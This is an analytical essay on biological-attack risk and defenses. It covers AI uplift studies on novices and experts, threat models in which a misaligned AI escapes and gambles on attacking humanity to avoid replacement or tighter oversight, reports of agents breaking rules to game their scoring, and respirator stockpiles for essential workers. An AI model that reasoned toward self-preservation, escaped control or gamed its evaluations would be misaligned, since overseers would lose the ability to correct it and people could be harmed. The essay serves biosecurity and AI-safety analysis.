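This attacker also has less reason to care who dies. An electrical engineer's death adds no more to the toll than a retired teacher's, unless losing the engineer cuts off heating or water and more people die as a result. Deaths from hunger and cold would count as much as deaths from infection. Some mass killers want to spare certain people, as Aum did, but a contagious agent could infect them too. That risk may restrain a group with a large following more than a lone attacker with none.

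With a contagious agent, protecting one person can also save others. Suppose an attack infects 100 people, and each infected person infects 0.8 others on average. By the formula given earlier, about 500 people would eventually be infected. If masks or cleaner air lowered the average to 0.6, the total would fall to about 250. Cutting transmission by a quarter would therefore halve the number of people infected, so partial protection can be more useful than it seems.

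### Lack of desire or lack of skill

Attacks may be rare because almost nobody wants to carry one out. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy". American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that having the skills doesn't necessarily make people want to use them for an attack.

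The other explanation is that those who want to kill as many people as possible can't. Aum wanted to, had money and some relevant training, and still failed. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that one of them will eventually kill millions if AI makes it easy.

Two experts gave Olvera very different estimates of how many people in the United States already have the skill. Matt Sharkey of the research organization RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and more if industry is included. Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice it. If Montague is right, lack of skill might explain almost entirely why attacks are rare. But if thousands of people could already do great harm, as Sharkey's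 estimate implies, lack of desire must explain much more of it.

The two explanations can fit the same peaceful record but imply very different futures. A country of 100 million adults might have only ten people who would commit such an attack, each with a 1 in 100 chance of having the skill. Another country of the same size might have 1,000 such people, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Both countries would have an average of 0.1 capable attackers, which usually means none. If AI made the skill ten times more common, both would average one. The difference would become obvious only if nearly everyone had the skill, because the first country would then have ten capable attackers and the second 1,000.

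So a few years without an attack, even as AI improves, would not show that lack of desire is keeping people safe. The example also assumes that skill and desire are unrelated. If long training tends to weed out people who want to kill, or gives them more to lose, then AI that replaces the training would also remove that protection, and the danger would grow faster than in this example.

A third explanation, from Olvera, is that biological weapons are bad weapons. The attacker can't aim or time a contagious agent. Olvera writes that a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable for almost any real aim. AI makes those alternatives easier to use too, so it doesn't yet do much to change which weapon an attacker would choose.

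There is some evidence that extremists use AI for more conventional violence. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) opens with the case of a teenager arrested in Montreal in August. Police allege that the teenager, who is suspected of planning a school attack, may have used AI to prepare it.

Olvera's argument works well for coercers and most terrorists, who want a particular result, but is weaker for someone who wants as many deaths as possible. A mass killer may be drawn to an epidemic precisely because nobody can control it, which makes it useless to an attacker with a limited aim. The argument therefore explains why there are few such attackers, but it doesn't show that those few will choose another weapon.

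### How much AI helps people with different levels of skill

The best experiment on complete beginners found little benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modeled parts of the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use leading AI models with some safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

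So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI made success less likely) to 2.62. People with AI also got further on almost every step the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users became less convinced over time that the models were helping.

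Beginners do much better when the work stays on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The models often did even better alone, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants, but its results differ enough from those of the laboratory trial to suggest that practical work was holding beginners back.

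Bad advice from the models also held the beginners back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the laboratory trial's conversations in a study for RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* reports that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. Beginners' clumsiness therefore explains only part of the disappointing result, and a trial with current models might well find a larger effect.

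Richard Moulange, who works on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thinks researchers have focused too much on beginners. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he argued that AI most helps people who already have some training. Experienced programmers likewise get more out of AI coding tools than people who have never programmed. He pointed to Anthropic's tests on biologists with doctorates, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave little help with weapons-relevant tasks and Claude Opus 4 gave a meaningful amount. With Claude Opus 4.5, the biologists came close to a limit the company had set in advance as critical.

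Wiblin pictured this as an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success rises with expertise. Advice makes little difference at either end, because people at the low end will fail anyway and people at the high end don't need it. On a standard curve of this shape, the same amount of help might raise a beginner's chance from 2% to 5%, a partly trained person's from 38% to 62%, and an expert's from 95% to 98%. The curve shifts with the task's difficulty. Wiblin suggested that only a state program might benefit from AI on the hardest projects, such as mirror bacteria, while beginners might gain most on the simplest ones.

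The curve shows who gains most individually, but the overall danger also depends on how many people at each skill level would try. In this invented example, AI would add about 30 successes if 1,000 beginners tried and two or three if ten partly trained people tried. Moulange's argument is strongest for tasks so hard that a beginner's chance stays near zero even with help, which is how the laboratory trial looked in 2025.

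Other evidence mostly supports Moulange. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, suggests that people with university training in biology may gain more than beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience benefited more from AI, but nearly all the participants were beginners, so the trial could barely test this.

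The most serious known case, the 2001 anthrax letters, may also fit. Moulange's example of a highly capable individual is Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax expert at an American biodefense laboratory, who allegedly sent them, although nobody has proved this conclusively. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described five cases that the company disclosed in September, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Because such research can have innocent purposes, these cases are better evidence of who can use the tools than of who intends to kill.

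### Whether laboratory skill will remain a barrier

Many laboratory practitioners are less worried. Those Olvera interviewed had decades of hands-on experience, and they consider making biological weapons difficult in ways that improved written advice may not fix. Olvera adds that robotics and automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs. She also thinks advocacy groups have an incentive to dwell on worst cases, while the people who know most rarely write in public.

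Moulange replies that AI has already acquired much of the tacit knowledge that normally comes from experience. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, human experts scored 22% on questions in their own specialties, teams of experts scored about 40%, and the best AI model in early 2025 scored about 45%. The test covers problems that stop trained scientists, though it doesn't measure manual skills such as pipetting.

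Some laboratory scientists agree with Moulange. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience to keep people safe.

Official assessments fall between these views. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence that AI gives practical help mixed. It cites one recent study that found AI helped substantially, and several earlier ones that found little or no help but were small and quickly became outdated. In October, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026)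 also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models were getting better at biology questions but still struggled to complete one full design task.

The practitioners seem right that answering questions well is not the same as making something work, and right to ask why anyone would choose this weapon. But their case depends on hands-on skill staying scarce, and the evidence for that is getting weaker. The main trial used models that are now well over a year old and participants chosen for their inexperience, so it gives little reassurance about what a trained biologist could do with the models of late 2026.

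### Making attacks kill fewer people

Since a mass killer gains from every death, a defender should keep buying protection as long as it saves lives at an acceptable price.

An attacker who wants mass casualties may give no warning, because they have no demand to announce and benefit if doctors mistake the first cases for an ordinary illness. At the rate of spread estimated for the original Covid-19 virus, stopping an unchecked outbreak two rounds of infection earlier would make it about an eighth as large. Protection that works before anyone recognizes an attack is therefore especially useful.

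Denial is less likely to discourage this attacker than it is to discourage a coercer, because an attack that kills fewer people than hoped still achieves something. Denial might still persuade the attacker to use another weapon. Aum turned increasingly to chemicals after its biological efforts failed, and its chemical attacks killed people. A government would usually still prefer a chemical attack to a biological one, because a chemical attack can't grow into an epidemic.

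A failed attempt gives investigators a chance to stop the next one. If the Japanese police had tested the samples from Aum's foul-smelling release, they might have discovered the program before the subway attack. Measures such as screening DNA orders can also keep some people who want to kill from gaining the ability. Physical protection is useful whether potential attackers lack the desire or the skill, and it would still save lives if some had both.

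If most deaths come from the rare largest attacks, a defense that can cope with a hundred patients but not a million would fail to protect most of the people who could be saved. Hospital beds and drug stocks run out in an attack that large, so defenders also need ways to stop an outbreak from growing.

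## Attackers who want humanity disabled or extinct

An attacker who wants humanity out of the way might need to kill everyone, or might only need to leave too few organized people to resist or rebuild, even if billions survive.

### How many people would have to die

Killing everyone is extremely hard. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, describes investigating with an engineer and a mathematician whether an AI could do it. They began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for any AI to wipe out. They ended up somewhat less confident, concluding that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible, and that a pandemic was one plausible cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually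 revive the species. To leave fewer than 8,000 survivors out of 8 billion people, an attacker would have to kill more than 99.9999%.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that this is the wrong test. Conquerors rarely kill all the people they want to control. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The group argues that an AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace.

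But the Dutch surrender is an example of coercion. The country still had nearly all its people and most of its industry, and it surrendered because further resistance looked pointless. A disabling attack has to remove people's ability to resist, which would normally require losses far above 0.01% of the population. Nobody knows where the threshold lies between that figure and 99.9999%, and it probably isn't a fixed share.

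Whether a society keeps functioning during a pandemic depends heavily on who is missing from work. Suppose a country's water and power systems fail when a third of their workers are absent. A disease that killed 5% of people at random would kill about 5% of those workers, and the systems would keep running. But if another 30% stayed at home because they were ill, frightened or caring for relatives, the systems would fail, and many more people would die for lack of clean water and heating. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Andrew Snyder-Beattie compared civilization to riding a bicycle, because it needs momentum and is hard to get moving again after a collapse.

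The main things to protect against a disabling attack are vital services, government and industry. An electrical engineer's death matters more to an attacker who wants to disable humanity than to one who wants mass casualties. Someone must also have the authority to ration food, organize a defense and order a data center to shut down, and factories must keep producing spare parts.

These attackers also need the damage to last for different lengths of time. Someone who wants extinction for its own sake fails if a few thousand survivors rebuild over the following centuries. A misaligned AI may need people out of the way only until it can protect itself, so a fast recovery would hurt its plans much more than a slow one.

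### What an AI might want

A misaligned AI could kill a great many people without wishing to harm them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of all people would die, on average across the possible outcomes. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction in that case at about 25%, but calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

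Most of the extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, comes from AIs expanding their industry across the planet and killing people as a by-product. Killing during the takeover itself adds about 5 points, and an active wish to kill people about 4. Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would care about people at least slightly at 85%. Slight concern might be enough to save everyone, because keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. One commenter put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the most likely result of a takeover. The 25% estimate therefore depends heavily on a guess about AI motives.

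Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people while taking over. A very powerful AI might secure control with few deaths, but a weaker one would be in more danger from people who could still fight back. The AIs most likely to want humanity disabled may therefore be those only moderately more capable than people.

In the incidents that came to light during 2026, AI agents broke rules to learn how they were scored or to finish their tasks, which are much narrower goals than disabling humanity or causing its extinction.

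These incidents show that agents can treat rules as obstacles, which an AI planning a takeover would also need to do. They are not evidence of a wish to harm humanity. An agent that wants a high score has good reason to keep the people who run the test alive. We can also infer little from these incidents about what a more capable AI would want, or whether it would ever consider people an obstacle.

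People can also give an AI a hostile goal on purpose. In the early days of GPT-4, somebody set up a system called ChaosGPT and told it to cause human extinction, which it wasn't capable of doing. Snyder-Beattie was struck that people debate how likely it is that anyone would make an AI that tries to kill humans, when somebody had already made one for fun. ChaosGPT wasn't misaligned, because it was pursuing its user's goal. Making AI systems more obedient would not help against such a user. Training them to refuse such goals would help only with models that the user can't alter, and anyone can alter a model whose weights are public.

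### The argument that an AI might gamble

Some people think biological defenses will soon be irrelevant. They expect that a superintelligent AI that shared human interests would develop better protection than people could prepare now, and that one that wanted people dead would defeat whatever they had prepared.

Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that this overlooks the AIs in between. In his example, a misaligned AI has escaped from its developer but isn't wildly superintelligent, and other laboratories are about to finish more powerful systems with different goals. If the escaped AI waits, one of those systems, or the people in charge of them, will probably shape the future without it. So it might find a way to survive a catastrophe and attack humanity to stop the other laboratories, even if the attempt would probably fail.

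Greenblatt has made a similar argument. An AI has good reasons to wait, because it may later have more robots, more money and a larger role in the economy. But it might act sooner if it is impatient, or if it fears that a newer model with different preferences will replace it or that people will get better at detecting and controlling misaligned systems.

Call p the AI's chance of getting what it wants by attacking now, and w its chance if it waits. An AI that cared about nothing else would attack whenever

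p > w

An attacker who wanted humanity disabled or extinct would attack if that gave it a 5% chance of success and waiting gave it 2%, even though it expected to fail. Few governments would accept those odds unless they were about to lose everything anyway.

Deterrence by denial is hard against such an attacker. Defenses that reduced p from 5% to 3% would make an attack less likely to succeed but wouldn't deter it, because p would have to fall below w, which is 2%. People could also try to raise w. If an AI believed it had a 10% chance of getting much of what it wanted by cooperating, it would have no reason to attack for a 5% chance. Greenblatt suggests that impatient AIs would be more willing to accept deals with people, though it isn't clear how people could make such offers believable. Competition between laboratories probably lowers w, because each new model has less time before a better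 one overtakes it.

The gamble makes sense only for an AI that cares what happens after it is replaced and expects its replacement to have different goals. An AI that cared only about its current task would have no stake in what its successor did, and one that expected its successor to share its goals would lose little by letting it take over.

### An attacker that depends on its victims

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that still relied on human industry would destroy itself by killing everyone. It might soon lose its electricity, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts for them. The chips that run AI systems last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job, and other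 organizations have found it difficult to copy.

An AI could try to learn all these skills first, but it would have to practice them to be confident that it could manage alone. AI Impacts points out that people would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or force skilled people to keep working for it, but it would then need the cooperation of many people in several countries, which is harder to get than the help of a few accomplices.

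Vermeer's team also thought independence from people was one of four things an AI would need to cause extinction. The AI would also have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems involved, and both persuade people to help it and hide its actions for long enough. The team expected extinction to require further action after society had begun to collapse, so an AI that failed along with society could not complete it.

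The same problem arises in a disabling attack that leaves most people alive, because a power plant stops if its operators are too frightened to come in, just as it would if they were dead.

The prospect of its own destruction would not deter an AI that didn't mind dying. AI Impacts acknowledges that some humans commit murder-suicide, but argues that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power and get rid of people. That seems right for an AI that acquired its goals by accident. It is less reassuring about a system like ChaosGPT, whose user gives it the goal of human extinction, because such a system would need to survive only until it had achieved that goal.

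### How little might be enough

The usual reply is that an AI could do without most of the world's industry and would need only enough to keep some copies of itself running while it rebuilt. Greenblatt thinks it would need some kind of independent industrial base, which robots or people under its control could operate.

The people who died would leave behind a lot of equipment. Suppose a surviving AI had 100,000 working chips, each of which lasted six years in use, and ran only 1,000 at a time. Its supply would last 600 years if unused chips never deteriorated. Some would deteriorate, but the AI would still have much longer than six years to learn how to make new ones. Electricity would be more urgent, because most grids would probably fail within days or weeks without staff. The AI would need its own power supply from the start.

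A base that small would be easy to damage. The AI would have few robots for repairs or defense, and it could do much less computing with 1,000 chips than with 100,000. Even a modest number of organized survivors might find the base and cut off its power. People can shut the AI down if it leaves much of civilization working, but destroying nearly everything leaves it very little to rebuild with.

The objection from dependence seems strong against an AI with good prospects, which would risk a great deal by attacking for no clear benefit, but it is much weaker against a desperate one. In the earlier example, the AI expected a 95% chance of failure, and being unable to rebuild would be one way to fail. The problem of rebuilding lowers p, but it rules out an attack only if it lowers p below w.

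Automation is gradually making the rebuilding easier. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes watching for the point at which a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people, and considers it plausible within five to ten years. The timing is disputed. In a debate in Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra describes AI systems combined with mines, factories, chip plants and the robots to run them, which could make their own repairs and keep their power plants running if everyone died of a plague.

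An AI might risk an attack before then, because a base that could barely maintain itself might be enough. An AI that already ran most of industry would have less reason to attack, since people would depend on it and it could wait. An AI would probably be most tempted to attack between those stages, when robots could keep a small base going but people could still replace the AI or switch it off.

A power plant that needs fewer workers is easier to keep open during a pandemic, but it is also easier for an AI to run without any people. Automation is probably still worthwhile for other reasons, but governments could at least track which power and chip plants can run without human staff, which is easier than checking an AI's intentions.

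### Humans who want everyone dead

Unlike an AI, a person who wants human extinction doesn't have to work out how to get supplies once humans are gone, because they have no plans for afterwards. Few people fit this description, though the groups Aum Shinrikyo and R.I.S.E. came close.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that nobody can yet create a disease that would kill everyone, because the science isn't advanced enough. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, that protection would disappear much sooner. This would happen even if every AI system refused to help with weapons, because somebody who wanted extinction could use what other scientists had learned.

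A commenter on the post thought that some states had probably had the ability for decades, but that no state with enough money wanted the world to end. If so, the worry is that the ability will spread to smaller groups, some of which, like Aum, do want the world to end. The commenter also thought the internet had made it easier for people to discover such ideas, become obsessed with them and find others who share them.

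Planning for people who want human extinction may be a distraction, since far more people are reckless or want to kill a limited number. A large institution seems more likely to kill millions, by accident or on purpose, than a small cult is to kill everyone. A government focused on fanatical outsiders might also try mainly to keep information from amateurs and give too little attention to trained people who already work in laboratories.

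A comparison of expected deaths can support this criticism. An attack that killed all 8 billion people would kill 20 times as many as one that killed 400 million. If the smaller catastrophe were 100 times as likely, it would account for five times as many expected deaths among people alive today. Someone who also counts all the people who would never be born might still put extinction first.

Respirators, clean air and early detection would save lives whether an outbreak threatened 5% of people or all of them, so there is much less practical disagreement about these defenses. The dispute matters more for measures that would help mainly in one case. Refuges would be most useful in a near-extinction, while better safety rules in large laboratories would mostly prevent accidents. The critics make a good case for working first on defenses that help in both cases, but they don't show that extinction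 is too unlikely to deserve any dedicated funding.

### An estimate of 1% to 3%

Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the chance of a biological catastrophe threatening human survival within our lifetimes was something like 1% to 3%, a personal judgment for which he gave no calculation. For comparison, he cited a Center for Global Development estimate of about a 50% chance of a pandemic at least as bad as Covid-19 within 25 years.

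Mirror bacteria were the only part of the risk he estimated separately. He had previously put the chance that they would cause extinction at 1% to 2%, and he thought it had fallen to perhaps 0.25% because nearly all the relevant scientists now oppose making them. He estimated that this consensus had reduced the risk by a factor of two to four, which implies a range of 0.25% to 1%, so his new figure is at the most optimistic end. He also considered human diseases a much greater extinction risk than attacks on crops or the environment.

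If 1% to 3% describes the current risk, most of it must come from something other than mirror bacteria. Snyder-Beattie didn't divide the rest among accidents, states, terrorists and AI systems, so defenders can't use the estimate to work out how many attackers want extinction. The estimate also concerns human survival, and an attack could disable humanity without threatening its survival.

A 2% chance over 50 years is about 1 in 2,500 per year. Nobody can check such a number against past cases, because there are none, and another expert could reasonably choose one several times higher or lower. But the risk deserves attention even if the estimate is rough. If 2% were ten times too high, a 0.2% chance of losing 8 billion people would still equal 16 million expected deaths.

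### What is different about defending against an AI

An AI can't catch a disease, so the risk of blowback restrains it only if it needs the people who would fall ill, and it needs them less as more work is automated.

An AI's immunity to disease also changes how much people gain from slowing an outbreak. Delay is normally very useful because it gives scientists time to develop a vaccine or treatment, but an AI could keep working during those months, for as long as it had power, while people were sick or isolated at home. The extra time would help people most if enough of them could safely go out to find the AI and shut it down. The workers needed for this might not appear on the usual lists of essential workers.

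An AI may also attack repeatedly. Snyder-Beattie's defensive plan, which combines protective equipment, safer buildings, early detection and medical treatments, assumes that someone will stop the attacker after the first attack. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he expected powerful countries to defeat a state that used biological weapons, and the whole world to hunt for a terrorist. He was more worried about an AI, which might be spread across many servers and direct people who believed they were developing countermeasures. He still thought it reasonably safe to assume that people could stop the attacks. That seems optimistic if the AI is hidden and has prepared a way to survive.

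Suppose a society has a 90% chance of getting through any one attack. If nothing changed between attacks, it would have an 81% chance of getting through two and about a 35% chance of getting through ten. In reality, people would learn from each attack, but they would also tire and run short of supplies. Respirators have a large advantage over vaccines against repeated attacks, because the same respirator can protect its owner against the next agent.

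The AI might also attack in several ways at once. Planners usually treat disasters as independent. If a severe pandemic and a long national blackout each had a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year, and were unrelated, both would happen in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average. An attacker able to cause both could make them coincide. Snyder-Beattie said cyberattacks and drones could make defense against an AI substantially more complicated, and he conceded that his plan would not be robust if nuclear weapons or something similar had also destroyed infrastructure. Respirators that people already had at home should still work.

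Defenders would probably have AI systems helping them, but that help might not come quickly enough. Snyder-Beattie thinks a hostile AI could have an advantage even over more capable AIs protecting people, because the defenders would have to manufacture huge numbers of masks and filters, which takes materials, machines and time even with better planning. He thinks existing human technology is probably enough to make these defenses, so people could make them before they were needed.

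## Keeping essential workers alive

Most plans for surviving a severe pandemic start with respirators for the people who supply food, water and power, so that they can keep working. A lethal disease can stop those services even while nearly everyone who runs them is still healthy.

### Fear and absence

In what Gopal and colleagues call a "wildfire" pandemic, an obviously lethal airborne disease is contagious enough to infect most of the workers who have to go out, even while everyone else stays at home. (In their other scenario, a "stealth" pandemic, a disease infects most people before its serious effects appear.) A lockdown works only while workers deliver food and keep the water running. If too many of them die, fall ill or refuse to come in, some households run short and go out for supplies. This spreads the disease, more workers stay away, and eventually public order breaks down.

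Essential workers need good protection that they trust, because fear alone could keep them at home even when cases are falling.

During the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12% nationally and by up to 25% in the worst-hit districts, largely because people feared infection, according to research cited in *Developing Contingency Plans to Protect Vital Sectors in Extreme Pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2026). Ebola killed a large share of the people it infected but infected far fewer people than Covid-19 or flu.

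Liberia is good evidence that fear keeps people from work. It is weaker evidence of how their absence would affect an industrial country, because a harvest shrinks gradually as workers leave, while a power plant may run normally until it can't fill a shift and then stop.

Quarantine makes the problem worse. Control-room operators work close together, so one infection can send a whole shift home. Suppose a plant has five crews and a two-week quarantine. One infection a week, each time in a different crew, would keep two crews, or 40% of the operators, at home even if nobody had died. The US Department of Homeland Security's pandemic plan also projects 40% absenteeism in an extreme pandemic, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*.

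Covid-19 was much less lethal than Ebola, but it still left a third of American water utilities short of staff. Output from meat processing plants, where people stand close together and shout over the machinery, fell by 40% at its worst point.

### What two respirators can do

A disposable N95 mask is supposed to block 95% of particles. Gopal and colleagues cite tests in which N95s blocked 57–86% of coronavirus particles when worn loosely and 79–90% when worn correctly. That gives the correctly worn masks a protection factor of only about 5 to 10, though other tests have found 10 to 100. An elastomeric respirator seals better against the face and usually has a protection factor of at least 100.

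In a typical workplace, someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, would infect at most about one person every four minutes on average. If that person wears a respirator with a factor of 100, only a hundredth of the particles they breathe out get into the room. If a colleague wears one too, only a hundredth of those get through to the colleague's lungs. The colleague's exposure falls by

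100 × 100 = 10,000

If the risk of infection falls in proportion, four minutes of contact becomes 40,000 minutes, or about four weeks without a break. That equals 83 eight-hour shifts.

Based on the same figures, someone who works five shifts before anyone notices they are ill spends 2,400 minutes at work and would infect an average of 0.06 colleagues. With a workplace reproduction number that low, an outbreak dies out almost immediately.

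This depends on several assumptions, and small departures from them matter a lot. For example, some elastomeric respirators have a valve that lets out unfiltered breath. With those, the combined factor is only 100, an infection occurs every 400 minutes, and the same sick worker would infect about six colleagues. Newer models filter both inhaled and exhaled air.

A poor fit can reduce protection just as much. If leaks reduce both masks to a factor of 10, the combined factor is again 100. Andrew Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the mask he brought to the interview would fit about 90% of faces without any training, but warned that a beard would be a problem. People who can't get a seal can use powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a hood or mask, but these are expensive and can be very loud.

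People also have to keep the masks on. If two colleagues take theirs off together for 1% of a shift, those five minutes or so account for 99% of the exposure, and the combined protection factor over the whole shift drops from 10,000 to about 100. If they take turns instead, so that one of them is always masked, it drops only to about 3,400. A rule against eating together could therefore protect workers more than a better filter would.

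The starting figure of four minutes comes from measles, and an engineered disease might spread faster. Snyder-Beattie argues that people breathe out only so much aerosol, which limits how contagious any respiratory disease can be. He thinks essentially nothing would get past a factor of 10,000. Aerosols also reach the eyes, but the lungs have about 10,000 times their surface area, and people can improvise goggles much more easily than respirators.

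Mirror bacteria would be harder to keep out. If they were blowing in from soil and trees, masking colleagues would not help, and a worker would have only the 100-fold protection of their own respirator. Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a decent chance that this would be enough. If it weren't, people might have to improvise powered respirators from vacuum cleaners and air filters, but nobody has tested these well enough to rely on them.

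### Eating and sleeping

Nobody can eat or sleep in a respirator, so workers need clean places to do both. For a disease that spreads only between people, an ordinary home is clean enough if nobody in it is infected, but workers who live with family or housemates can't be sure of that. Snyder-Beattie suggests that people who run a power plant would probably be safest living at the plant.

Some companies housed their workers during Covid-19. James Mulhall, the lead author of the contingency study, considers the chemical company Braskem a great example of how to do this in an emergency. Braskem and several utilities paid their workers well and protected them. He considers the Foxconn iPhone factory in China, which had about 200,000 employees, a great example of what to avoid. Its workers were short of food, badly paid and exposed to infection, and some protested.

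The successes were small, and it isn't clear how well they would scale. A crew of 40 can sleep in converted offices, but a meatpacking plant with 2,000 workers would need something closer to a temporary town. An infection could also spread easily among people sleeping without masks in shared rooms, so a site would need to keep infected people out, for example by testing or isolating workers before they moved in. Workers who are afraid for their families may not agree to leave them for months. Good pay helps, but a respirator for each person at home might help more.

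Farm work has related problems that respirators in the fields would do little to solve. Many American farm workers live in crowded housing, travel to the fields together and have no paid sick leave, so they may catch a disease outside work and come to work sick. Undocumented workers make up 41% of the crop workforce and may be reluctant to ask the government for help.

### How many workers are vital

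Roughly 55 million Americans were classed as essential during Covid-19, and estimates of how many of them are vital range from about 12 million to 45 million. The nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated the proportions of vital workers by reviewing each job category in critical infrastructure. Mulhall and colleagues applied those proportions to the American workforce to get the highest estimate.

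| Group | Workers (millions) | Share counted as vital | Vital workers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11 | 100% | 11.0 |
| Healthcare | 17 | 100% | 17.0 |
| Other industry | 22 | 39.1% | 8.6 |
| Other services | 18 | 38.4% | 6.9 |
| Military | 2.86 | 40% | 1.1 |
| Total | | | about 45 |

Mulhall and colleagues also worked out a minimum of about 14 million essential workers. At that level, restaurants and food shops would close, and drivers would deliver food to people's homes. Half of essential energy and telecommunications workers would stay on. Hospitals would postpone all non-urgent care, so only a fifth of healthcare workers would keep working.

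Healthcare accounts for nearly half of the difference between 14 million and 45 million vital workers. The number therefore depends heavily on what a government is willing to shut down. It also depends on how long the emergency lasts, since delaying a hip replacement or a pump inspection for three months is much safer than delaying it for a year.

### Respirators needed and available

Mulhall and colleagues estimated how many sufficiently protective respirators the United States would need in the first three months of an extreme pandemic, and how many it could get to vital workers in time. They counted elastomeric and powered respirators and military gas masks, but not N95s.

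They used a Monte Carlo simulation, a standard way of handling many uncertain numbers at once. For each input, such as the share of hospitals with a stockpile, the researchers chose a range they were 90% confident contained the true value. A computer then picked a random value from every range, calculated the result and repeated this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final answer is.

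They assumed that between 25% and 82% of essential workers are vital, that 70–100% of those need more than an N95, and that each needs one or two respirators because some will break or go missing. With middle values, that is 27 million workers × 0.85 × 1.44, or about 33 million respirators. These are the results from the 2025 version of the study:

| | Best estimate (millions) | 90% range (millions) |
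|---|---|---|
| Needed for all vital workers | 33 | 16–65 |
| Available in national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 | 0.86–2.7 |
| Available after adding manufacturers, shops and private workplaces | 7.1 | 4.2–12 |

The United States could therefore equip only about one in five workers who need a respirator, even if it found nearly every suitable one in the country. Many of the inputs to this estimate are weak. The hospital figures rely on surveys from 2012 and 2015, and about 4.8 million of the 7.1 million respirators are extrapolated from a survey of private employers. But the high end of the supply range is below the low end of the range for need, so there would probably be a shortage even if the estimates were substantially wrong. Federal departments also bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024. Including all of them would raise the total to just under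 10 million, still less than a third of the requirement.

Keeping respirator factories open, along with enough of the postal service, telecommunications and energy supply to support them, would take about 270,000 respirators. The national stockpile had an estimated 440,000. The ranges for these two figures overlap, so the stockpile might not have been enough, but the comparison suggests that a government should first equip the people who make respirators.

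The 2026 version of the study still concludes that needs far exceed stockpiles, and recommends five backup measures for a country caught without enough:

1. Find more protective equipment by redistributing it, repurposing it and deciding who gets it first.
2. Improve the air in workplaces and change how people work, for instance by rearranging shifts.
3. Plan safe housing for workers on site.
4. Deal with the social and economic problems that make some workers more likely to fall ill.
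5. Prepare other ways to meet basic needs if infrastructure collapses.

Redistribution could add the most respirators quickly, because most of the supply is in private workplaces, including many that would close in an emergency. A furniture factory's respirators could go to a water plant, but someone would have to know where they were and have the authority to take or buy them. The earlier version of the study also suggests assigning respirators by job risk, with powered ones for hospitals and food processing, elastomeric ones for most other indoor work, and N95s for people who work outdoors or alone.

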